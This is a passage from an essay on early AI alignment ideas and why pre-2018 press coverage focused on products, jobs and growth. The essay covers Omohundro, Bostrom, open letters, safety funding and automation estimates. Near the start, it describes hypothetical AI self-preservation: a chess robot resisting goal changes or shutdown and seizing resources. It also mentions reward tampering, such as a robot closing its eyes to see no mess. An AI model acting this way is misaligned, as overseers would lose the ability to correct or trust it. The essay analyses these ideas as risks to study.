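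A system with several goals has to weigh them against each other. A chess robot that also plays checkers, for example, has to decide how many games of checkers are worth one game of chess. Economists represent such weightings with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent whose preferences do not fit any utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles forever.

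Competitors can take money from anyone with inconsistent preferences, so markets and evolution tend to eliminate such preferences, but only where someone is already exploiting them. A system that can inspect its own design can look for all its inconsistencies before anyone exploits them. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to end up close to the rational agents of economics textbooks.

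If the robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then win fewer games, or from switching it off, because it would then win none. Extra computers, energy and matter would help it win more, and its goal gives no weight to the people who own them. Nobody has to program the robot to defend itself or to steal for it to behave, as Omohundro put it, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

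Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. A system might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let others see it, to deter attacks. A badly worded goal could also make a chess robot useless rather than dangerous. If its goal is to maximise the number in an internal counter of wins, it can raise that number without playing any chess. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he defined the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he wanted designers to counteract them.

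Omohundro's argument is most convincing for a system that plans over the whole world. The chess programs of 2008 planned only moves on a board, so they had no representation of a power switch and no reason to protect one. Omohundro had much more powerful systems in mind, but he did not show that people would build them as single-minded maximisers. Mark Waser objected in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, which would make highly capable systems less of a threat than Omohundro believed. A decade later the argument still irritated some academics. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) takes the argument from a Vox article, which it describes as well written but misguided.

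Many people object more simply that a truly intelligent machine would realise that winning chess games forever is a silly goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to answer this objection in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could have counting the grains of sand on a beach, or making as many paperclips as possible, as its final goal.

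Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man was irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be extremely good at planning, including arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, there may be moral truths that motivate everyone who fully understands them, but a machine might plan extremely well without understanding them.

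Bostrom accepted a few limits on which levels of intelligence and goals could be combined. A very simple machine could not have a very complicated goal, and a machine whose urgent goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) noted that Bostrom's replies to his critics rely on the possibility of somebody giving a machine stable and overwhelmingly strong final goals. A critic can grant this and still doubt that anybody will. Bostrom's best reason for thinking they might was that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values.

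Bostrom combined this thesis with instrumental convergence, his version of Omohundro's argument, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival, are useful for almost any final goal. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Into the newspapers, 2014 to 2017

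These arguments had few readers outside philosophy and computing until Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, turned to better-known scientists. According to The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest*, he "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries" to issue a warning. In the spring of 2014, Hawking, Tegmark, Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek published an opinion article, which The Independent ran as *Stephen Hawking*.

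They began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas in which Johnny Depp's character becomes a superintelligent computer. They then discussed autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and loss of control in the long term. They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on these issues, and asked readers to consider what people could do now to improve the odds. They did not mention the goals or values of machines, or explain why people might lose control of AI.

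The Daily Dot complained about a headline on the technology website io9 that said Hawking thought AI could be "our worst mistake in history". Those words do appear in Hawking's article, but they refer to dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. TechRadar based its headline, *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, on a passing reference to Apple's voice assistant, and joked in a caption that the computer character Cortana would never harm humanity. BioEdge's *What’s the big deal with artificial intelligence?* reported that the article got only modest attention, although two major publications had run it.

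Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a bestseller. It argued in full that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and it called for much more research on how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The press reported his comparison widely. Readers of those reports heard more about Musk's worry than about the book's argument, which was much harder to fit into a headline.

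The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) described it in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* as a private meeting of AI leaders and other researchers, paid for by the institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute published an open letter on 11 January. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), counted over 70 scientists and safety researchers among the signatories in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Russell, Yudkowsky, all three founders of DeepMind and the president of AAAI. By late 2015, nearly 7,000 people had signed.

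The letter was mild. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the version printed in a journal, says that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" is important and timely, and that it should involve economics, law and philosophy as well as computing. The letter asks that AI systems "do what we want them to do", which is close to a definition of alignment. It did more than any other document to bring the alignment community and mainstream AI researchers together. But the list of research priorities that went with it put short-term questions before long-term ones, and the first short-term question was how to optimise AI's economic impact.

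CNET reported that experts had signed a letter to protect mankind from machines. *The Telegraph*'s headline, that top scientists were calling for caution, was closer to the letter's text.

Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) listed 15 outlets that covered the letter. Eleven were technology, science or business publications, such as *Wired*, ZDNet, the *Financial Times* and *Industry Week*. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), published the day the letter came out, gave a slightly shorter list. Neither list includes any of the five American newspapers that Chuan and colleagues sampled, although the institute may not have named every outlet. The people most likely to read about the letter already followed technology or business news.

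Four days after the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. He said he wanted to "support research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity", according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The six outlets on Galef's list of coverage of the donation all cover technology, business or start-ups. A gift from a billionaire is a business story, whatever the money is for. The institute awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 projects that summer.

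The next important publication was a technical paper. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which asked machine learning researchers to work on accidents. They used a cleaning robot to explain five problems:

- It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes.
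- Its owner cannot check every job, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- It should try out new mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- What it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that researchers could study the safety problems it listed without invoking extreme scenarios. The Verge accurately described the paper as Google's list of problems in robot safety. The story was therefore about a company's research on robots, and researchers doing a content analysis would probably classify it under science and technology.

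In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with about $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation financed mainly by a co-founder of Facebook. He wanted the field to build machines like the robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has to find out what people value. In its announcement, the university tried to preempt the usual coverage by dismissing the evil robots of science fiction. It gave the example of a domestic robot that cleans the bath with somebody's white dress because nobody has told it that the dress is worth more than a clean bath.

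The Future of Life Institute met again in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, and produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. The tenth is that designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure the systems' goals and behaviour stay aligned with human values. The other 22 cover topics including research funding, privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in weapons. Leading researchers were now willing to endorse value alignment, but it was one item on a long list, and *Business Insider*'s headline focused on Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk having backed the 23 principles.

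### How many people, and how much money

The best estimate of the community's size at the time comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar for AI Impacts. He first published it on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence.

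| Year | Estimated spending | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost entirely MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Mostly growth at MIRI, with the first researchers in industry |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | More than 50 organisations, many of them on small grants |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres as well |

MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Farquhar thought that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four people working full-time on safety, most of whom had only just arrived, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. The four technical groups for which he gave numbers therefore had about a dozen people in total. This total excludes the strategy researchers in Oxford and all the academics with grants, many of whom worked on safety part-time.

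Farquhar acknowledged that these estimates were rough. To estimate the companies' spending, he asked researchers how much of their time they devoted to safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. He did not know when the Future of Life Institute's grantees would spend their money, so he assumed that they spent nothing in 2015 and 37 per cent in 2016. His method probably exaggerates the growth. When a researcher left a poorly paid job at a non-profit for OpenAI, the cost in his figures rose about tenfold, but the amount of work may not have changed. On the other hand, he excluded computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as proving that a program does what its designers specified, if they did not consider their work AI safety.

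None of these errors is large enough to affect the comparison with the AI industry. AI Impacts provisionally estimated that equity deals with AI start-ups were worth about $5 billion in 2016 and growing by around 50 per cent a year. Investors put about $760 into start-ups for each dollar spent on safety. The McKinsey Global Institute, which included spending by the large technology companies, estimated $26 billion to $39 billion for the same year, or between $4,000 and $6,000 for each dollar spent on safety. These ratios give an idea of how many more people were available to talk to reporters about the industry than about safety. They do not show that society was spending too little on safety, because building products and doing research are different kinds of spending.

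Safety spending roughly doubled each year, growing faster than start-up investment. In March 2017, a month after Farquhar's post, the Open Philanthropy Project announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Counting all of it as safety spending would have nearly doubled his forecast for 2017.

### Choosing not to be heard

Some of the silence was deliberate. Farquhar noted that the field did little work specifically on outreach, largely because "all organisations are stepping carefully" to avoid messages that might frame the issues unconstructively. He pointed out that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did a good deal of outreach in the course of other work, arguably including *Superintelligence*, but he thought the gap might be worth filling in the next year or two.

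Kerry Vaughan gave the general reasoning in another 2017 post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, about how the movement should spread its ideas. Complicated ideas lose their qualifications as they pass from person to person, and the mass media remove more of them than books or long conversations do. People then remember the distorted version and resist the real one. The treatment of Hawking's article three years earlier fits this description well.

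The Puerto Rico organisers had acted on a similar worry. They kept journalists out and agreed that nobody would repeat what anybody else had said without permission, so that AI researchers could talk candidly. MIRI had already sold the Singularity Summit when its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced in 2013 that it would concentrate on mathematical research and leave more of the outreach to others.

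Still, the community did seek publicity. Tegmark recruited Stephen Hawking to write for newspapers, and his institute proudly collected the coverage. Members of the community wanted to reach influential readers, especially AI researchers, and feared looking like cranks to them. Their caution also came late. Farquhar and Vaughan were writing in 2017, after celebrities had made the subject famous. Hardly any journalists had asked about it before 2014, so the community's caution can at most have somewhat reduced coverage that was already scarce.

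### How outsiders saw them

Journalists who spent time with these researchers often liked them. For *Our science-fiction apocalypse*, Labaree (2014) interviewed experts on catastrophic risk and was happy to report that "the effort to prevent human extinction is making progress". But even he was more interested in extinction than in how to specify an AI's goals, and he treated AI as one of several exotic ways the world could end.

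The most detailed critical account is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, each activity brings in new members and strengthens the beliefs that attracted them. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and read papers that other forum members have posted. They also argued that members' moral convictions and factual claims had fused, so outsiders need to understand the culture before they can judge the claims.

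Ahmed and colleagues trace the community to the early 2000s but say its ideas entered the mainstream only recently. They attribute this partly to the large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. Their testimony is useful because, as critics of the movement, they have no obvious motive to understate its influence. Like the newspaper counts, their account suggests that the community's ideas had not spread very far before 2018.

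Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a broader complaint from the issue of *First Monday* in which their paper appeared, that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Rich technologists, including Musk, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, did pay for much of the alignment research before 2018. A field that depends on a few donors may well avoid conclusions that those donors would dislike. But Wiener, a professor of mathematics, asked about machine values decades before they funded the field, and he blamed a human mistake about purposes, not a lack of research funding.

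Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more even-handed. It suggests that researchers who worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world outside the universities, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is visibility, since a reporter who wanted an AI expert before 2018 would usually call a company or a computer science department, and most of the people who had thought hardest about machine values worked at neither.

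## First explanation: companies, economists and governments chose the subjects

Public debate about AI before 2018 may have centred on technology and economics because people debate the subjects they are given material on. AI companies often gave reporters press releases, products to try and executives to quote. Economists supplied forecasts about jobs, and governments supplied plans for growth. Hardly anyone supplied material on machine values, so the question could be neglected without anyone suppressing it.

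Journalism scholars had described the mechanism decades earlier. In 1982 the communication scholar Oscar Gandy coined the term "information subsidy" for material that a source pays to prepare so that journalists can produce stories more cheaply. In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett argued that reporters tend to "index" the range of views in their stories to the range they hear from people in power. Reporters who work this way will ignore a question if everyone in power ignores it.

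### What companies gave to newsrooms

The best-known evidence is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), in which Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. The articles date from 2018, just after the period in question, but British newsrooms are unlikely to have changed much in a few months. According to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products included smartphones, running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation.

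Industry was also the largest group of sources, supplying 33 per cent, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. The Oxford Martin School's press release describes the 33 per cent as a share of articles, but Nielsen later called it a share of sources, which fits the study's own abstract better. Industry's share was nearly twice that of universities and six times that of government, so on Nielsen's reading academics made up about 17 per cent of the sources, governments made up between 5 and 6 per cent, and more than 40 per cent came from elsewhere.

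Brennen pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. The same had happened in the United States, where the *Columbia Journalism Review* counted 95 newspapers with a weekly science section in 1989 and 19 in 2012. A general reporter can turn a product announcement into an article in an hour, but needs much longer to find out whether the product works. Few reporters had the knowledge to find out whether its designers had given it the right objective.

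*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a companion article, argues that British news outlets shaped readers' expectations of AI through their choice of sources and the comparisons they offered. The researchers thought that readers were being led to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could together solve nearly any problem. News articles presented AI as an answer to cancer, renewable energy needs and coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether something else might work better. For readers who expect AI to solve nearly everything, the obvious questions are when it will arrive and who will sell it.

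Researchers have found much the same elsewhere. For *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (2021), Brantner and Saurwein searched Austrian news from 1991 to 2018 and found 45,034 reports that mentioned automation, robots, algorithms or AI. The coverage was optimistic overall, and discussion of who was responsible for the risks centred on industry. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, an overview from the German research centre CAIS, says that an economic view of AI was gaining ground partly because business people dominated as spokespersons. According to a Reuters Institute article, Canadian newspapers covered AI more as business news than as science, and quoted very few critics. The article also cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found positive evaluations and economic framing.

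As with the American newspapers, counts of sources cannot show whether companies or editors chose the subject, but editors had their own priorities. All six British outlets could draw on the same announcements, yet the right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while the left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy.

### A Go match and a chatbot

A company could give reporters a lot of material with a single event, as DeepMind did when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind announced the match weeks ahead, put up a $1 million prize and streamed all five games from a hotel in Seoul. Reporters got fixed dates, a famous opponent and a new result every day or two.

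The match made the front page of *The New York Times*, according to *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo* (2020), a comparison of Chinese and American coverage. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present the program as non-threatening, which the researchers attributed to cultural differences and different understandings of Go. So although DeepMind staged the match and got journalists to write about AI, it did not fully control how they framed it. Officials were watching too, and two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced it would spend about a trillion won, or $860 million, on AI over five years.

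DeepMind built AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin, so when it was ahead in the match, it played moves that looked wasteful to professionals. This was a small example of how an objective shapes a system's behaviour, but nobody had reason to worry about it, because DeepMind only wanted AlphaGo to win.

Eight days after the last game, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist abuse. Its makers plainly did not want this, so reporters had an occasion to ask how a company gives a learning system the right goals. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues studied the international coverage. According to Brantner and Saurwein's summary of the study, reporters blamed Tay's code or its conversations with people, and named Twitter users as responsible more than twice as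 often as they named Microsoft. They also adopted the company's reasoning that it bore no responsibility.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best evidence that companies could keep a question of values out of the news. Tay gave reporters an event that raised the question, so they can't have ignored it for lack of one. They had no specialist of their own to explain the event, and Microsoft had an explanation ready.

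### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment*. The paper estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation.

Frey and Osborne took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing the ones they were most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They gave 37 of the 70 a 1, according to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019).

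For the other 632 occupations they used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. They expected three kinds of work to resist automation: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and social work such as persuading or caring for people. They used nine of O\*NET's ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, to measure these. The classifier combined an occupation's nine ratings into a score, *f*, and converted it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a score of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

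To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.89, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 a higher probability than a randomly chosen one labelled 0 about 89 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. But the test shows only that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings. If the researchers had mislabelled every occupation of a certain kind, the classifier would have learned the mistake and still scored well.

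Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. High-risk occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers in 2010, medium-risk ones 19 per cent and low-risk ones 33 per cent. The 47 per cent is the share of workers whose occupations machines could potentially take over "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It is not a forecast of unemployment, because Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate or how many new ones would appear.

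Frey and Osborne did discuss human values in their paper. They wrote that the main obstacle to automating creative work is "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly that they can be encoded", and that values change over time, vary across cultures and cause disagreement. Wiener and Russell had seen the same difficulty as a danger, but Frey and Osborne treated it as a reason why fashion designers would probably keep their jobs.

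### How the OECD's researchers reached 9 per cent

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, commissioned another estimate. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that two people with the same job title often do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Frey and Osborne had put retail salespeople at 92 per cent, but only 4 per cent of them could do their jobs without such interaction.

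Arntz and colleagues used a survey that had asked individual workers in 21 countries about their tasks at work. They started with the American workers and matched each to the probability of automation that Frey and Osborne had calculated for that worker's occupation. The survey recorded only broad groups of occupations, so each worker matched several probabilities. The researchers kept all of them, estimated how the probability depended on a worker's tasks, education and other characteristics, and then gave more weight to the matches closest to the estimate. They repeated these last two steps until the weights stopped changing. They used the resulting formula to predict a probability for each American worker from that worker's own tasks and characteristics, then applied it to workers in the other countries.

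With the same cut-off of 70 per cent, only 9 per cent of American workers were at high risk. The share was lowest in South Korea and Estonia, at 6 per cent, and highest in Germany and Austria, at 12 per cent. Arntz and colleagues added that even these jobs might survive, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

The second estimate is a useful correction to the first, but it is not independent of it. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any errors in the 70 hand labels carried over. Their method also tends to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle, which greatly affects an estimate that counts only jobs above a cut-off. Suppose five jobs have a 95 per cent probability of automation and five have a 5 per cent probability, so that half are above a cut-off of 70 per cent. If a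 new method changes the probabilities to 68 and 32 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but no job is counted as high risk.

A later OECD study shows how much the share of jobs considered at risk depends on the cut-off. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) reports that the study found 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70 per cent chance of automation, and another 32 per cent were "quite" vulnerable. The total, 46 per cent, is almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure, though for a different set of countries. Frey told the New Statesman (2020) that one OECD study had not shown "a single plot or figure" on its key argument, and that he did not think it improved on his analysis.

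Other critics examined the hand labels. Coelli and Borland pointed out that the experts had to assume that enough data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. The classifier's results also did not always match the experts' labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the experts had labelled restaurant servers as safe, while the classifier gave them a 94 per cent chance of automation.

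Coelli and Borland also tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities against changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. The probabilities did not help to explain which occupations grew or shrank once they had accounted for economists' existing classification of work as routine or non-routine and manual or mental. Five years is a short period for testing a claim about a decade or two, but the result gives no reason to prefer the newer method.

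### How the number travelled

The 47 per cent figure spread partly because it was easy to reuse. Anyone who knew how many people worked in each occupation in another country could multiply those numbers by Frey and Osborne's probabilities to get a figure for that country. Arntz and colleagues list results of about 35 per cent for Finland, 59 per cent for Germany and between 45 and more than 60 per cent across Europe. Coelli and Borland found similar exercises for Australia, Norway, Singapore, Japan, South Africa and, in a World Bank report, 40 developing countries.

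All of these estimates rest on the same 70 labels from Oxford, and on the assumption that a clerk in Helsinki does the same work as a clerk in Ohio, so they are less independent than they look. Each still gave local newspapers a headline of their own. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be* traces most of the headlines about massive job losses to the Oxford study.

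Consultants and officials also used Frey and Osborne's research. Deloitte worked with them in 2014 to estimate that 35 per cent of British jobs were at risk of automation, and in 2015 the BBC published an online quiz based on the research that let readers look up their own jobs. That November the Bank of England's chief economist, Andy Haldane, warned that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk. The White House's economic report of February 2016 used the same probabilities to estimate that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour were vulnerable. The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) describes how Frey and Osborne's paper also led to a research programme at Oxford on the future of work, supported by the bank Citi.

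The OECD's lower estimate received less attention, even though the OECD is well known. The London School of Economics blog post *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?* calls the 47 per cent figure a "killer fact" that politicians, business leaders and economic institutions had all repeated, and describes the OECD study as "predictably underreported". The study did reach some general readers, since the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) presented its results that November.

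Consultancies also forecast how much AI could add to economic growth. In 2016 Accenture estimated AI could double annual growth rates in twelve developed economies by 2035. Its model treated AI as a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital, so some of the extra growth followed from that assumption. In June 2017 PwC said AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, more than the combined output of China and India at the time. Both firms had an interest in high forecasts because they sell advice to companies that want to adopt AI.

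McKinsey was more careful about jobs, estimating in January 2017 that existing technology could automate about half of the activities people are paid to do but could fully automate fewer than 5 per cent of occupations. A hurried reader could easily mistake "half of activities" for "half of jobs" and conclude that McKinsey had confirmed Frey and Osborne's estimate.

### What governments wrote in 2016 and 2017

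Vicsek (2026) writes in *Disappointment or hype* that political decision-makers and technology entrepreneurs both contributed to the idea that AI was a revolution. Between October 2016 and October 2017, the American, Canadian, Chinese and British governments all published plans, reviews or reports on AI. The United States produced three: *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an accompanying research and development plan, and a December 2016 report on automation and the economy.

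| Document | Growth and jobs | Rivalry between states | Safety and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, main report, October 2016 | Uses of AI in business and government, with jobs left mostly to the December report | Advises watching for milestones in other countries | A chapter on fairness, safety and governance |
| United States, research plan, October 2016 | Research that markets may underfund, and a larger workforce | Notes that the US no longer publishes the most papers on deep learning | Two of seven strategies, one on ethics and one on safety |
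| United States, economic report, December 2016 | The main subject | Little | Little |
| Canada, strategy, March 2017 | C$125 million, mostly to train and keep researchers | Competition for talent | One of four aims, on economic, ethical, policy and legal implications |
| China, State Council plan, July 2017 | A core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | World's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Laws, ethical norms and safety assessment, with first versions by 2025 |
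| United Kingdom, industry review, October 2017 | An extra £630 billion for the economy by 2035 | To be the best place in the world for AI businesses | A framework for explaining decisions made with AI |

Government reports repeated the economists' and consultants' numbers. White House economists wrote in December 2016 that estimates of the share of threatened jobs ranged from 9 to 47 per cent, giving the OECD's lower figure the same prominence as the higher one, which was unusual. The British review took its £630 billion figure from Accenture. Jérôme Pesenti, who ran an AI business, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, wrote the review. They made 18 recommendations, most of them on data, skills, research and getting companies to use AI.

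China's plan is the most openly competitive. It describes AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth, and sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. It also treats risk more seriously than the British review does, warning about changes in employment, threats to privacy and challenges to law and ethics. It says that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but says much less about what "controllable" would mean for a machine with its own goals.

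The Chinese government could also influence coverage more directly than the others. In May 2017, two months before the plan came out, it told Chinese websites not to show AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie live, according to a leaked directive. Brantner and Saurwein cite research by Zeng and colleagues, who found that economic framing predominated in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and that critical discussion of AI's social and ethical effects was absent. Economic framing also predominated in debates on WeChat, a social media service.

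The American documents discuss alignment most directly. In 2016 the White House held public workshops, including one on safety and control, and asked for public comments, and MIRI submitted some. The main report considers the possibility of superintelligent machines escaping human control, and concludes that such long-term worries "should have little impact on current policy". The reason given was that the government should do much the same thing whether or not the worries were justified: work on the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems, and fund research on the longer-term ones.

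The research plan has a passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It says that AI systems may eventually be able to improve themselves, as Good had predicted, and asks for research on how they could learn people's values and keep their original goals when they change their own software. The American government had therefore listed alignment as a research priority by October 2016, but in a short passage near the end of one of the plan's seven strategies, and the plan was written mainly for people who fund research.

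### Tone and silence

Reporters' choice of sources explains the tone of the coverage well. Executives talk about what their products can do. Brantner and Saurwein cite a study by Allen and Castro of American technology coverage from 1986 to 2013, which found that claims about problems came more often from civil society and government than from industry. Few reporters could check what executives told them, so business stories tended to be favourable.

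This explanation doesn't account as well for why so few people discussed alignment, partly because some of the loudest warnings came from industry. Elon Musk ran two technology companies, and 12 per cent of the British articles mentioned him. Some of those articles must have been about cars or rockets, so fewer than 12 per cent can have reported his fears about AI. Still, he probably reached more readers than any of the researchers whose ideas he drew on. DeepMind's founders had signed the 2015 letter, and employees of Google and OpenAI had helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If newspapers had simply repeated what people at AI companies said, they would have printed a fair amount about safety.

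The 47 per cent figure is a harder case for this explanation, because it came from the same small circle as the worry about superintelligence. When Frey wrote the paper, he belonged to an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology that Nick Bostrom directed, and he and Osborne thanked Bostrom and several of his colleagues for their suggestions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared ten months later. Both works became famous, but only the paper gave officials something they could use. A finance ministry could calculate how many of its own country's jobs were at risk, but it had no similar figures for the risk that a machine would pursue the wrong goal.

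The alignment community was interested in jobs too. The Future of Life Institute's website hosts Osborne's slides on how he and Frey labelled the 70 occupations, and the institute's list of research priorities began with AI's economic impact. A journalist looking for a story at the institute could therefore have ended up writing about employment.

Material from companies, economists and governments seems to have crowded out other subjects, since newspapers have limited space and politicians have limited time. But official documents and company researchers also provided material on alignment, and most journalists did not report it. Journalists also chose a more alarming figure over the OECD's 9 per cent, so they were not simply printing whatever the most respectable source supplied.

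Quoting fewer executives might not have drawn much more attention to alignment. The obvious alternative was a computer science professor, who would almost certainly have worked on something else. Whether the professor mentioned alignment would have depended on what AI researchers thought of the problem.

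## Second explanation: AI researchers saw no live problem

Before 2018, many of the best-known AI researchers thought alignment was not yet a problem, and they told reporters so. If they were right, the public missed very little, and newspapers wrote about products and jobs because there was little else to report.

The researchers' case began with the fact that every working system was narrow AI, built for one kind of task. AlphaGo, for example, could only choose moves in Go. Nobody knew how to build a machine with general abilities, so it was hard to say what goals such a machine would have or how they might go wrong. Talk of superintelligence could also draw attention away from the faults of existing systems. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie were still making that argument years later in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*.

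Researchers also had reason to fear exaggeration. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. British funding shrank after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report in 1973, and American funding shrank in the late 1980s, around the time the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Warning that machines may take over the world implies that they are powerful, and a public that believed this might be disappointed again.

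The worry about distraction is the weakest part of this case. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years of *The New York Times*, too few to have drawn much attention away from other topics.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who taught at Stanford and was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, gave the most quoted version. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* carries an early 2015 interview in which he compared preventing evil AI with fighting overpopulation on Mars. People may colonise Mars one day, he argued, and the colony may become crowded and polluted, but nobody can usefully work on that now. He said evil AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

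Ng claimed that the danger is centuries off and that work done now would be useless. The second claim could be true even if the danger were only decades off. Somebody who set out in 1900 to make jet airliners safer, for example, would not have known where to start.

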